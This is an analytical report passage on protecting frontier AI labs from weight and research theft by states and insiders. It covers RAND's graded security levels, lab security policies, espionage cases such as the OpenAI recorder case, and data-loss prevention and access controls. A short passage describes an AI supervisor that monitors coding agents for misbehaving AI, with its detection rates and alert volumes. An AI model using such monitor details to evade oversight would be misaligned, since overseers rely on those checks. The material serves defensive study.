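As of early December 2026, no court, government or lab had publicly shown that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The public evidence consists of phishing, a disputed allegation about a chip company, an employee accused of illegal recording, and cases from other industries. Critics can reasonably ask why a lab should spend heavily and slow down its researchers to prevent a kind of theft that nobody has publicly confirmed.

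They can add that many of the people giving warnings also sell protection. Proofpoint sells email security. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", which is a guess. The same article quotes Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, who thinks that having so much value concentrated in a few AI companies makes them bigger targets. His reasoning is sound, but he invests in companies that sell insider detection.

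Supporters reply that a successful theft of weights would probably stay secret, since RAND found that most intrusions by highly capable groups go unnoticed for years. This reply is stronger if a theft was unlikely to become public. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at 50 per cent. If a theft had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of news should lower that estimate to about 47 per cent. If the chance of it becoming public were 80 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

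RAND's interviews suggest that the lower chance is closer to the truth for the best operations. But the absence of evidence can never raise the estimate, and it is a mistake to take it as a sign of how good the spies are. Cases like Xu's offer better support. The MSS spent years pursuing a jet engine fan, so it would be surprising if it had no interest in frontier AI, which the labs themselves say could reshape economies and warfare.

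A lab cannot infer from that interest which employees to distrust. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and some Trump administration officials describe the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, Mint reported. A lab that treated all its Chinese researchers as suspects would drive away people it needs and would still miss someone like Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia.

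## The case for one graded programme against both

Supporters of a third view argue that a lab should not have to choose between planning around employees and planning around spies, because limiting access and checking outside software to stop one also makes theft harder for the other. In their view, the lab should work through a single series of increasingly strict security levels, starting with cheap and widely useful measures, and stop when the next level would cost more than the secrets are worth.

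Uncertainty about whether states or employees pose the greater risk is a good reason to run one graded programme against both. Suppose one control cuts the risk from each by 30 per cent, while another costs the same but cuts only the risk from employees, by 60 per cent. The first reduces the lab's total risk by 30 per cent however that risk is divided. The second does better only if employees account for more than half of the total, and it achieves almost nothing if they account for very little. A lab that cannot tell which threat is larger may sensibly prefer the first.

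Meserole (2026) took a similar position before a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said that "the novelty of frontier AI capabilities does not demand novel security practices", and listed access controls, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and continuous monitoring among the foundations. He did not divide them by the kind of attacker they stop. But almost any lab could claim to have some version of these controls, so a graded programme also needs to specify how strict each one should be.

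### How RAND graded the defences for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out such a programme in detail. They consulted 20 experts, including four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in HUMINT and one AI researcher. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Participants used worksheets to judge which theft techniques each of the five grades of attacker could carry out, and how well various measures would stop them. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

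The researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences. They took a gap between the two as a sign that a security level was too weak or stricter than necessary, and adjusted the level.

A high score means many of the experts thought a technique was feasible. It does not measure how often anyone uses the technique. The panel was small, with only one specialist in supply-chain attacks, and the report omits the scores for individual techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their levels as a rough "center of mass" of expert judgement and warn against using them as a compliance checklist.

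The workshop's participants consistently treated HUMINT as the most important category of threat. Seven of the 44 techniques belong to it: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining a financial or legal hold over the company, learning from former employees, and drawing secrets out in conversation. The participants also worried about employees who accidentally leak secrets in a conference talk or at a dinner. What these employees reveal is equally useful to a competitor's engineer and an intelligence officer, so training staff to recognise what is secret helps against both.

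The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. Attacks on these weaknesses succeed mainly because the defender has been careless. The case for a single programme is strongest for these weaknesses, because a lab has to fix them no matter who it expects to attack it.

### What each level adds

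The levels for insights are cumulative, and they build on RAND's levels for protecting weights. The table lists some of the main additions.

| Level | People | Data | Suppliers and outside software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights | Software that detects intruders on devices and networks | No major addition |
| 2 | Structured departures, security training, protection for whistleblowers | Sharing only with teams that need the research, access by role, encrypted disks | Approved browser extensions only |
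| 3 | Screening of new hires, UEBA, random spot checks | DLP, sensitivity labels, formal compartments, no personal devices or USB drives | Audits of outside code, fixed versions, separate environments for copying unknown code |
| 4 | Reporting of relationships that could create pressure, travel approval, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, separate encryption keys for each compartment, traceable copies | Independent verification of hardware, no AI coding assistants run by outside companies |
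| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Isolated and shielded facilities, no staff working across the top compartments | Separate suppliers for different compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how a secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data. At level 1, she and anyone else with an employee login can open the whole recipe. At level 2, she asks her manager, and the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary of the part she needs.

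At level 3 the two teams work in formal compartments with codenames. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between these compartments before. An employee who collected summaries from many compartments would leave a conspicuous pattern, whether the summaries were for a start-up or an intelligence officer.

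At level 4, two people have to approve the request, and Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of those people prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across on a storage device under a two-person rule.

From level 2 onwards, Dr Chen's password does not open the full recipe, so the same control limits what a hacker could take with her stolen password and what she could take herself. But the people who developed the recipe still know it at every level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that even at level 5 an insider recruited by a state could take the secrets of their own compartment.

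Several level 4 measures for staff seem aimed mainly at states. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights would disclose all relationships that might expose them to coercion, which addresses seduction and extortion. The lab would also put restrictions on travel to countries where an intelligence service could approach them. Compulsory holidays have a broader use, because someone who takes over a job for two weeks may notice transfers or permissions that the usual holder, whatever their motive, has kept quiet about.

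### What a single grade hides

RAND's OC3 grade groups criminal hackers with insiders, although the defences against them only partly overlap. A lab that completes level 3 has both sets of defences, but until then it may be much better protected against one kind of attacker than the other.

Suppose a full defence against criminal hackers needs ten equally expensive measures, a full defence against insiders also needs ten, and four measures appear on both lists. Level 3 then requires 16 measures. A lab that has bought all ten measures against hackers is more than 60 per cent of the way to level 3, but it has only four of the ten it needs against its own staff. Another lab at the same percentage might have all ten measures against insiders and only four against hackers, so reporting progress as a single number does not show which defence is incomplete.

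The level 3 list mixes measures against different attackers. Protection against memory-corruption flaws mainly stops people who break into software, while clipboard controls and random checks of desks and devices mainly stop people who already have access. Formal compartments help against both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level, because they think the right order depends on a lab's circumstances. A lab that can afford only half of level 3 this year must therefore decide which attacker to deal with first.

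They also limit how far a lab can go without deciding which adversary it is defending against. They call levels 1 to 3 practical steps that labs can probably begin "independent of an organization's specific threat model", but say that whether the costs are justified, particularly from level 3 upwards, depends on the insights and adversaries involved. These statements are compatible, since a lab can begin level 3 without knowing whether it should finish. Levels 1 and 2 are cheap enough that the choice of adversary hardly matters. Beyond level 2, the experts disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the disruption.

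The word "insider" also covers more dangerous people at the higher levels. Level 3 is for people acting on their own, such as disgruntled employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't discuss operatives planted by a state until level 4, where they rely mainly on compartments to limit what such a person can reach. They say that planted operatives remain difficult to detect even then, and that the clearance required at level 5 is a more direct but still imperfect defence. A board told that its lab has reached level 3 and can therefore handle insiders may wrongly assume that this includes planted operatives.

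A lab that followed the levels strictly would also delay some measures that could help against lone employees as well as spies. Traceable copies, compulsory holidays and searches at the door all appear at level 4. The levels are not meant as a strict order of work, so a lab could adopt these measures early, but it would have a reason to do so only if it had considered which kind of theft worried it most.

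### What developers say they defend against

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the scope of the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, a set of requirements for protecting models that could help people make weapons capable of mass harm. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's summary of the change, the new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". The standard apparently still covered an unsophisticated employee stealing for personal gain, but it no longer covered a sophisticated one, even one acting without a state's help.

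The standard also left out state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic through new attack methods or compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the model should not meaningfully increase these programmes' ability to do harm. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 that month, it accordingly described the security measures as protecting the weights against "non-state threat actors". This reasoning is based on what a thief could do with the model rather than on who is likely to try to steal it, which is all a count of past thefts would indicate. It could justify leaving out a state that already knows how to make such weapons, but that state might still want the weights for other purposes.

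Many of the controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 would also hinder a state. They included compartmentalisation, temporary and approved access to weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and regular searches for hidden surveillance devices. A lab can therefore make spies' work harder without promising to stop them, which supports the argument that controls accumulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective from 2 April, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest recommendations concern models that could replace large teams of human researchers or dramatically speed up their work. Developers of such models should make a strong argument that the theft of weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves are backed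 by "top-tier states". Anthropic thought this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

But RAND did not design SL4 to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for one. SL4 might therefore fall short of what Anthropic was asking for. The company also said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors did not.

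The same recommendations cover "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", so a developer would need controls that even its chief executive could not get around. But these controls are meant to stop insiders from using or altering models to cause a catastrophe. An engineer who takes a training method to a start-up could do serious commercial damage without coming close to causing one. Because the policy addresses catastrophic risk, its limited coverage of ordinary trade secret theft does not show that Anthropic leaves its secrets unguarded.

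Anthropic planned to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", a goal it called "eyes on everything". The logs could help investigators with either kind of insider, though someone would still have to act on them. Anthropic also planned ambitious research projects on security "against the world's best-resourced attackers", and announced in April that it had launched them. Its notes on the next two versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy mention no change to the treatment of insiders or state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

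OpenAI made a much broader claim in October 2026, after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan. It said its security programme was designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The statement covers insiders, criminals and states but doesn't specify the level of protection against any of them. Anthropic's 2025 exclusions were less reassuring, but outsiders could learn more from them about where the protection ended.

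The case also shows that a real incident can fit the levels awkwardly. OpenAI employees found the recorder on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. According to CBS News, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true and he acted alone, he was an OC3 attacker, whom level 3 should be able to stop. Yet several of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose against hidden devices, including bans on outside electronics in secure areas and monitoring for covert radios, first appear at level 4.

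Behaviour analytics, a level 3 measure, might have offered an earlier clue. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. But employees look up meeting rooms every day, and it would be impractical for a lab to investigate each of them.

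## How insiders who start alone come to work for a state

An employee who starts out stealing alone can later steal for an intelligence service. Labs that plan for ambitious insiders and those that plan for spies may therefore be preparing for the same engineer at different times. The table lists four ways someone who starts with private motives can end up supplying a foreign government.

| Route | Who makes the first move | What the lab might notice |
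|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | The employee, who contacts an embassy, an official or a service | Copying before the offer; rarely the offer itself |
| Recruitment | The service, once the employee has shown some willingness | An odd job offer, if the employee reports it; later, searches outside their work |
| State backing | The employee, who applies for public money or a place on a talent programme | An undeclared company, an investor pitch, a prize or grant |
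| Sale through a buyer | The employee or a private buyer, with the state further down the chain | Outside work or a new job; perhaps never the state's part in it |

On any of these routes, the employee may have taken files before coming to a foreign official's attention. The lab probably has its best chance to catch the employee during this period, because they are working without training, equipment or advice.

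### Employees who volunteer

Most Americans known to have spied against their own government offered to do it. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), covers 173 people who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007. Roughly two-thirds of them volunteered, and a foreign service, a friend or a relative recruited the others. A volunteer can also recruit others. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and later recruited his son, his brother and a friend.

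Like the court record of AI thefts, the sample leaves out anyone who escaped notice, and volunteers may be easier to catch. They have to approach a foreign government, often at an embassy that the FBI is watching, and some offer their secrets to an undercover agent by mistake. If the FBI were twice as likely to catch a volunteer as a recruit, volunteers would make up two-thirds of the sample even if the two groups were equally common.

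AI engineers may also behave differently from these offenders, so the two-thirds figure is poor evidence of how many of them would volunteer, though it is good evidence that people do. Most of Herbig's subjects were military personnel, civil servants or contractors, and the government had vetted many of them for a security clearance. A military code has few buyers apart from foreign governments, so someone who wanted money for one had to find a foreign intelligence officer. An AI engineer with a secret training method can take it to a competitor or an investor instead, which is safer and may pay better. That would make volunteers rarer in AI. But engineers publish under their own names, travel freely and advertise their skills online, so an intelligence service can find them without waiting for an offer.

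Employees of private companies have volunteered to help foreign states. In 2006 Elliot Doxer, who worked in the finance department of the American internet company Akamai, emailed the Israeli consulate in Boston and offered to supply company information. An FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer collected documents from him for about 18 months, and in 2011 Doxer pleaded guilty to economic espionage. A company has little chance of seeing an email an employee sends to a consulate from home. It might see the employee gathering customer lists and contracts beforehand, but this would look like preparation for a new job.

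### Employees whom a service finds

An intelligence service can advertise for insiders instead of waiting for them to volunteer. In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese military intelligence was placing such adverts on professional networking and job sites. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes the warning as the agencies' first joint bulletin of its kind and puts the number of adverts in the thousands.

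ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) describes the method. Officers pose as human resources consultants for companies that look legitimate, and advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They read applicants' CVs to find people who might have access to useful information, then interview them online. They ask those they choose for a report on a subject such as China's trade or its relations with another country. They then push for more sensitive material and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service. Each report earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, and the agencies said that recruits may be offered more for more sensitive information (Gokce, *Beijing slams Five Eyes intel alliance over 'espionage'*, 2026).

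Recruiting through a job advert blurs the line between volunteers and recruits. The intelligence service places the advert, but the applicant makes the first personal contact, and unwilling people drop out at each step. An applicant who writes the first report from public sources has disclosed no secrets. By the time the client asks for something they know only from work, they have already taken the client's money and may not want to explain that to their employer. A lab could learn about the scheme at that point if the employee trusted it enough to come forward. The lab's own software would probably detect nothing, since the advert, the interview and the payment all take place elsewhere.

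The agencies listed as targets people with security clearances, military personnel, and people with indirect access to government information, such as journalists and think-tank staff. They did not name AI engineers, but the FBI's copy of the bulletin, IC3's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, also covers "anyone with access to classified or privileged information", which would include lab employees who brief officials. The method would also be easy to adapt to AI labs. A false consultancy could pay an engineer for a general report on training costs, then ask what the engineer's own lab had spent. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the accusation "ironic", saying that the alliance behind it carried out large-scale espionage worldwide.

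An intelligence service can also reach an employee through his ordinary duties, as happened with Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter. He managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so meeting Saudi officials was part of his job. One official gave him a luxury watch in London in 2014, and he later received money, some of it through an account in Lebanon. In return, he looked up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government. The official made the first move, and Twitter could first have noticed when Abouammo accepted the watch or when he opened records he did not need for his work with celebrities and broadcasters.

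In 2019 prosecutors charged Abouammo alongside Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, and Ahmed Almutairi, who had worked for the Saudi royal family, according to Zerkalo.az's *Бывших сотрудников Twitter обвинили в шпионаже в пользу Саудовской Аравии*. They accused all three of acting for Saudi Arabia without registering as foreign agents. Alzabarah, unlike Abouammo, never stood trial. Prosecutors said he met a Saudi official in Washington in May 2015 and began collecting data on users within days, eventually accessing more than 6,000 accounts. When Twitter's managers confronted him that December, he said he had looked at the data out of curiosity. They took his laptop and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

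### Founders who want state money, and thieves who sell

An ambitious employee may approach a government for the money it offers, without meaning to spy for it. China's central and local authorities run many talent programmes, which pay researchers and founders abroad to bring their work to China. The best known was the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. An applicant typically submits a CV and a proposal describing what they would develop and why China needs it. A university, company or local government often sponsors the application. Successful applicants may receive a salary, research funds, laboratory space, housing or capital for a company.

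Joining such a programme is not in itself a crime, and many scientists have done so openly. The danger comes from what participants promise. A US Senate subcommittee that examined the contracts in 2019 found some that gave a Chinese institution rights to the participant's inventions, required participants to recruit colleagues, or bound them to secrecy. A proposal can create pressure even without such terms, because an applicant who promises to reproduce a technology that only their employer has will need the employer's documents to do it.

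The government publishes what it wants and applicants decide what to offer, so no intelligence officer has to choose them or ask for a file. This makes the state's role hard to prove. An application is also a sales pitch, and may claim benefits for the country that the applicant cares little about. Linwei Ding applied to a Shanghai programme months after his main uploads, and the judge still found too little evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files.

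Prosecutors had a stronger case against Shannon You, a chemist who took formulas for the coatings inside drinks cans from Coca-Cola and other companies. They tied the theft to an application to the Thousand Talents Plan and to a Chinese company that planned to make the coatings. In 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding and You each wanted a business of their own, and a lab watching either of them would have looked for the same signs: uploads, an undeclared company, and unexplained dealings with a future partner.

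A thief can also supply a state without dealing with one. Robert Maegerle, a retired engineer from the American chemical company DuPont, sold details of its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to a California consultancy run by Walter Liew. Liew sold the process on to companies controlled by the Chinese government. In 2014 a San Francisco jury convicted Liew of economic espionage and Maegerle of trade secret offences. In AI, the buyer might be a start-up whose largest investor is a state fund, and the engineer who brought it a training method might never ask who the investor was. The lab would see only that the engineer had resigned and taken a new job. It could learn who funded the start-up only by investigating it, long after the engineer had taken the method.

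### The recorder at OpenAI

The most important recent case involves Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room. Investigators knew a great deal about his alleged actions before they knew his motive.

Alfozan is a Saudi national who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He was also a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm. On a podcast, he said that he wanted to gain experience in the United States before going home, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given him this advice in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. Many engineers abroad have similar plans, and his does not imply theft.

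Between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he allegedly used an AI productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, including where outside partners met staff. Company cameras recorded him near the conference room eight times in September, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. From 24 September someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build, hide and remotely control a continuous audio recorder, CBS News reported. On 30 September OpenAI employees found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television.

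The complaint offers substantial circumstantial evidence that Alfozan planted the recorder, but little indication of who was meant to hear the recordings. The room had no camera in September, so nobody filmed the installation. OpenAI then put one in, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card beside a second, similar recorder. OpenAI recovered no files from the first recorder's memory card. That recorder was built around a small circuit board that anyone could buy on Amazon for $24, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the hardware did not suggest that an intelligence service had made it.

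The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby on one-way tickets. OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, had pointed out that Alfozan booked the flight in advance. Alfozan was also due to start two months of parental leave in October.

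### Signs of a Saudi connection

Nine days after Alfozan's arrest, prosecutors described his ties to Saudi Arabia as they sought to keep him in custody. They said a member of the royal family had repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Alfozan agreed, but said he would stay until his stock vested. OpenAI had granted him stock worth $2.2 million on top of a salary of $385,000.

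These messages show a member of the royal family recruiting an engineer for a job. They do not show anyone recruiting him to steal, and almost any employee in his position would also have waited for the stock. But the offer could easily create a private motive, because someone about to join a national AI programme might want to arrive knowing OpenAI's plans.

Prosecutors also said that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and productivity tool, about the company's meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He looked for internal messages about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September. In August and September he was in touch with the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. These details come from the Financial Times, as reported in Romanian by Antena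 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

The searches are more troubling than the job offer because they were about the government he was talking to. But Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular go-between for Silicon Valley and the kingdom, so he also had social and professional reasons to want to know about such a visit. An OpenAI analyst who saw only the searches could not have told whether they were innocent.

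The family's tickets are equally hard to interpret. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government paid for the first set, and that after the arrest a member of the Saudi military bought the business-class tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country. The defence replied that the buyer was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. If the defence is right, the second set was a favour from a relative rather than help from the state.

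By late November, the evidence that Alfozan had made recordings was stronger, but his motive was no clearer. Investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The recordings totaled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with a foreign government, Antena 3 reported. Prosecutors said he had also photographed a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another company.

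OpenAI employees found the recorder about two days after someone apparently installed it on 28 September. But prosecutors dated the recordings to the whole of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. If both dates are right, someone recorded the earlier meetings with another device or by planting the same one before, and the bugging went undetected for several weeks.

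Prosecutors conceded in November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent, The Times of Israel reported. A few days later one of them, Nick Parker, told the court that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible only if prosecutors distinguish between holding secrets and being able to prove what he meant to do with them. The defence has described Alfozan as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. That could explain building a recorder, but it less easily explains dozens of recordings of colleagues' meetings, if prosecutors can prove that he made them.

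On 24 November the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said that no "spy story" was before the court at that point, according to The Times of Israel. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. The court was due to hear that request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, had set the trial for 20 January 2027. The defence has said it will seek a delay.

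At least three explanations fit the public evidence: Alfozan may have been recording for himself, to gather material that would make him more valuable to an employer in Riyadh, or for someone in the Saudi government. His purpose could also have changed over time. An official who learned that he already had the recordings could have asked for a copy without having to train or equip him, though no public evidence shows that any official did.

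### Responding before the motive is known

OpenAI had even less evidence in the nine days between finding the recorder and the arrest. It called the FBI, watched the room and kept its suspect on the payroll until agents were ready to arrest him, rather than confronting him as Twitter had confronted Alzabarah. The wait produced the footage from 5 October and the second recorder. It was also risky, because an employee who still has a badge and a laptop can keep collecting, and Alfozan's flight was only days away.

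Much of a lab's response in those days should be the same whoever the employee serves. The lab can search other meeting rooms, preserve logs before anyone deletes them, list the meetings held within range of the recorder, and quietly restrict the suspect's access to the most valuable files. Waiting to learn the motive would delay these steps without improving them.

Other decisions depend on the motive. If the employee acted alone, the lab mainly needs to recover his devices and find out where he was going to work. If a government directed him, the lab also has to consider whether that government recruited anyone else, whether its officers have other ways into the lab, and whether they already hold copies of what he collected. Outsiders who used the room also need to know about the recordings. Prosecutors said OpenAI's executives had met government officials there around the time of the installation.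 Those officials would want a warning even if the lab thought a foreign state was unlikely to buy the recordings, because a warning takes little effort and lets them change plans that someone may have overheard.

A lab in this position can use different standards of proof for different decisions. A modest chance that a state has the recordings is enough reason to search more rooms and warn the people who met there, but not to tell staff that a colleague was a spy or question others who share his nationality. If OpenAI had treated the recorder as a purely commercial matter until someone proved otherwise, it would still have been waiting for proof in December.

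## What access limits and data-loss prevention can stop

A lab can, without knowing whom a thief works for, limit what its staff can open and check what leaves its systems. These controls protect very large files much better than small ones, and they are more likely to stop someone in a hurry than someone who can take years.

### How DLP software recognises a secret

Before DLP software can work, people have to decide what to protect. The lab lists its sensitive material, such as the design of a training run, and grades it by sensitivity. Authors then label their own documents, or software labels everything in a particular folder. The label may be a visible heading, a hidden field in the file or both. Software can read labels quickly and accurately, but this helps only if the label is correct and still attached.

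DLP can also examine a file's contents. The simplest method is to search for patterns, such as a project's codename or the standard format of a password. This catches careless mistakes well, such as an engineer pasting an access key into a public forum. It also flags many innocent messages, since people use project codenames in routine messages to their team.

A more precise method uses fingerprints. The software calculates a short number, called a hash, from the contents of a sensitive file and stores it. Any other file with the same hash is almost certainly an exact copy, but changing a single character produces a completely different hash. To detect edited copies, the software can also hash small, overlapping pieces of the file, such as every run of eight consecutive words. A 500-word page contains 493 of these runs, and changing one word alters at most eight of them, so at least 485 still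 match. A summary of the page in different words might not match any.

The software makes these comparisons in several places. A program on each work laptop can inspect a file when an employee prints it, copies it to a USB drive or attaches it to a message. A network check inspects outgoing traffic, which it usually has to decrypt first. Another tool searches the company's cloud accounts for sensitive files shared with outsiders. All three have gaps. The laptop program does not run on a personal phone, for example, and the cloud tool covers only accounts that the company manages.

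The lab also decides what the software does after a match. It can record the transfer, warn the employee, ask for a reason, hold the file until a manager approves it, or block it and alert the security team. Recording doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it stops a theft only if someone reads the record in time. Blocking stops the transfer immediately, but it also stops legitimate transfers that produce a match.

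### Why code and copied text are harder to recognise

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software that relies on file labels can miss text or code copied into a new document, because the new document may carry none of the original's labels. With a screenshot, the software also has to extract the text from the image before it can compare it with anything. Google's DLP relied on identifying information that Linwei Ding's copying had removed. Software that matched fingerprints of the text itself would have been more likely to detect any passages he copied word for word.

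Source code is even harder to protect with data-loss prevention. Engineers change it every day, so fingerprints quickly go out of date. A lab's codebase also includes a lot of public software, and matches with that software raise false alarms. Engineers' work also involves sending code to repositories, test machines and AI coding assistants throughout the day.

The valuable part of a codebase may also be tiny. A new training method might take up 20 lines out of 50,000, or 0.04 per cent. A rule that reacts only when someone sends out a tenth of the codebase would miss those lines, while a rule that reacts to any 20 lines would constantly interrupt engineers. The software cannot identify which 20 lines matter unless a researcher has marked them.

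Level 3 of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale for protecting insights adds controls on the clipboard and screen captures, and tags that the file system enforces. Level 4 adds data-loss prevention software with "file tainting", which works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program reads a sensitive file and then writes a new one, the kernel can mark the new file as sensitive too. The mark follows the information through copying and conversion, so the software no longer has to recognise the contents.

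With tainting, a program that has read one sensitive file may pass that file's mark on to everything it writes afterwards, including harmless files, and somebody has to decide when to remove it. Tainting also cannot track a secret that an employee remembers or photographs with a phone.

### How many alerts a lab can check

No independent public figures seem to exist on how many thefts DLP catches at AI labs or how often it flags innocent transfers. RAND placed DLP at level 3 based on expert judgement rather than measured detection rates. A vendor's accuracy figure would not show how well DLP works at a given lab, because that depends on how well the lab has labelled its files and how the thief alters them.

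Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for a security team. Google logged about six million uploads and downloads a day when Ding worked there. If its software had wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the security team would have received 600 false alarms a day, which would take 100 hours to check at ten minutes each. A lab with 100,000 transfers a day and the same error rate would get ten false alarms a day, which one person could check in under two hours. But over a year that person would clear about 3,650 innocent transfers and might see only one or two real thefts.

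The closest published figures come from a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 described an AI supervisor that examines a sample of the work the company's coding agents do for staff. The supervisor flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week. Other AI tools filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one pilot test the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 staged attacks, but neither it nor the staff had found a seriously dangerous action in real use.

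These are the company's own figures, and the supervisor was monitoring for misbehaving AI rather than theft by employees. The figures still illustrate how a monitor can do well in a test yet produce far more alerts than people can read, nearly all of them about nothing serious.

A lab can avoid part of this problem by restricting where files can be sent. Software can detect a transfer to a personal storage account from the address alone, without judging whether the document is secret. A ban on such transfers will sometimes block harmless files, such as an employee's payslip, and it will miss a thief who uses an approved destination.

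### Fewer people with access, for less time

People can't upload files they can't open, so access limits reduce how much DLP has to catch. The basic method is to set up a need-to-know group for each project, with an owner who adds and removes people as their work changes. Removal is easy to neglect, and an engineer who joins four projects in four years and keeps every permission can open four times as much as the current job requires.

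Labs can limit access further by making it temporary. In 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to the most critical systems. Anyone who needed access would have to request it from a coworker for a limited time and give a business reason. Anthropic said major technology companies already used this pattern widely.

By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the process for granting access to its model weights. An employee who wants access has to use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

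Granting access to the weights only for limited periods, with a second employee approving each request, makes a stolen account much less useful. Suppose 50 engineers have permanent access. Over a 30-day month, that gives a thief a total of 36,000 hours in which a stolen account can reach the weights. If each engineer instead makes two four-hour requests a month, the total falls to 400 hours, or about 1 per cent as much. Outside those hours, an intruder has to persuade a second employee to approve a new request.

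The same measure does less against the engineers themselves, because they can wait for an approved session. The approver sees the stated reason but may not see what happens afterwards. If Google's employees did swipe badges for one another as a favour, as Ding's intern testified, some engineers would probably also approve a friend's request without reading it. A lab could reduce these risks by choosing the approver from another team and checking a sample of sessions against the reasons given.

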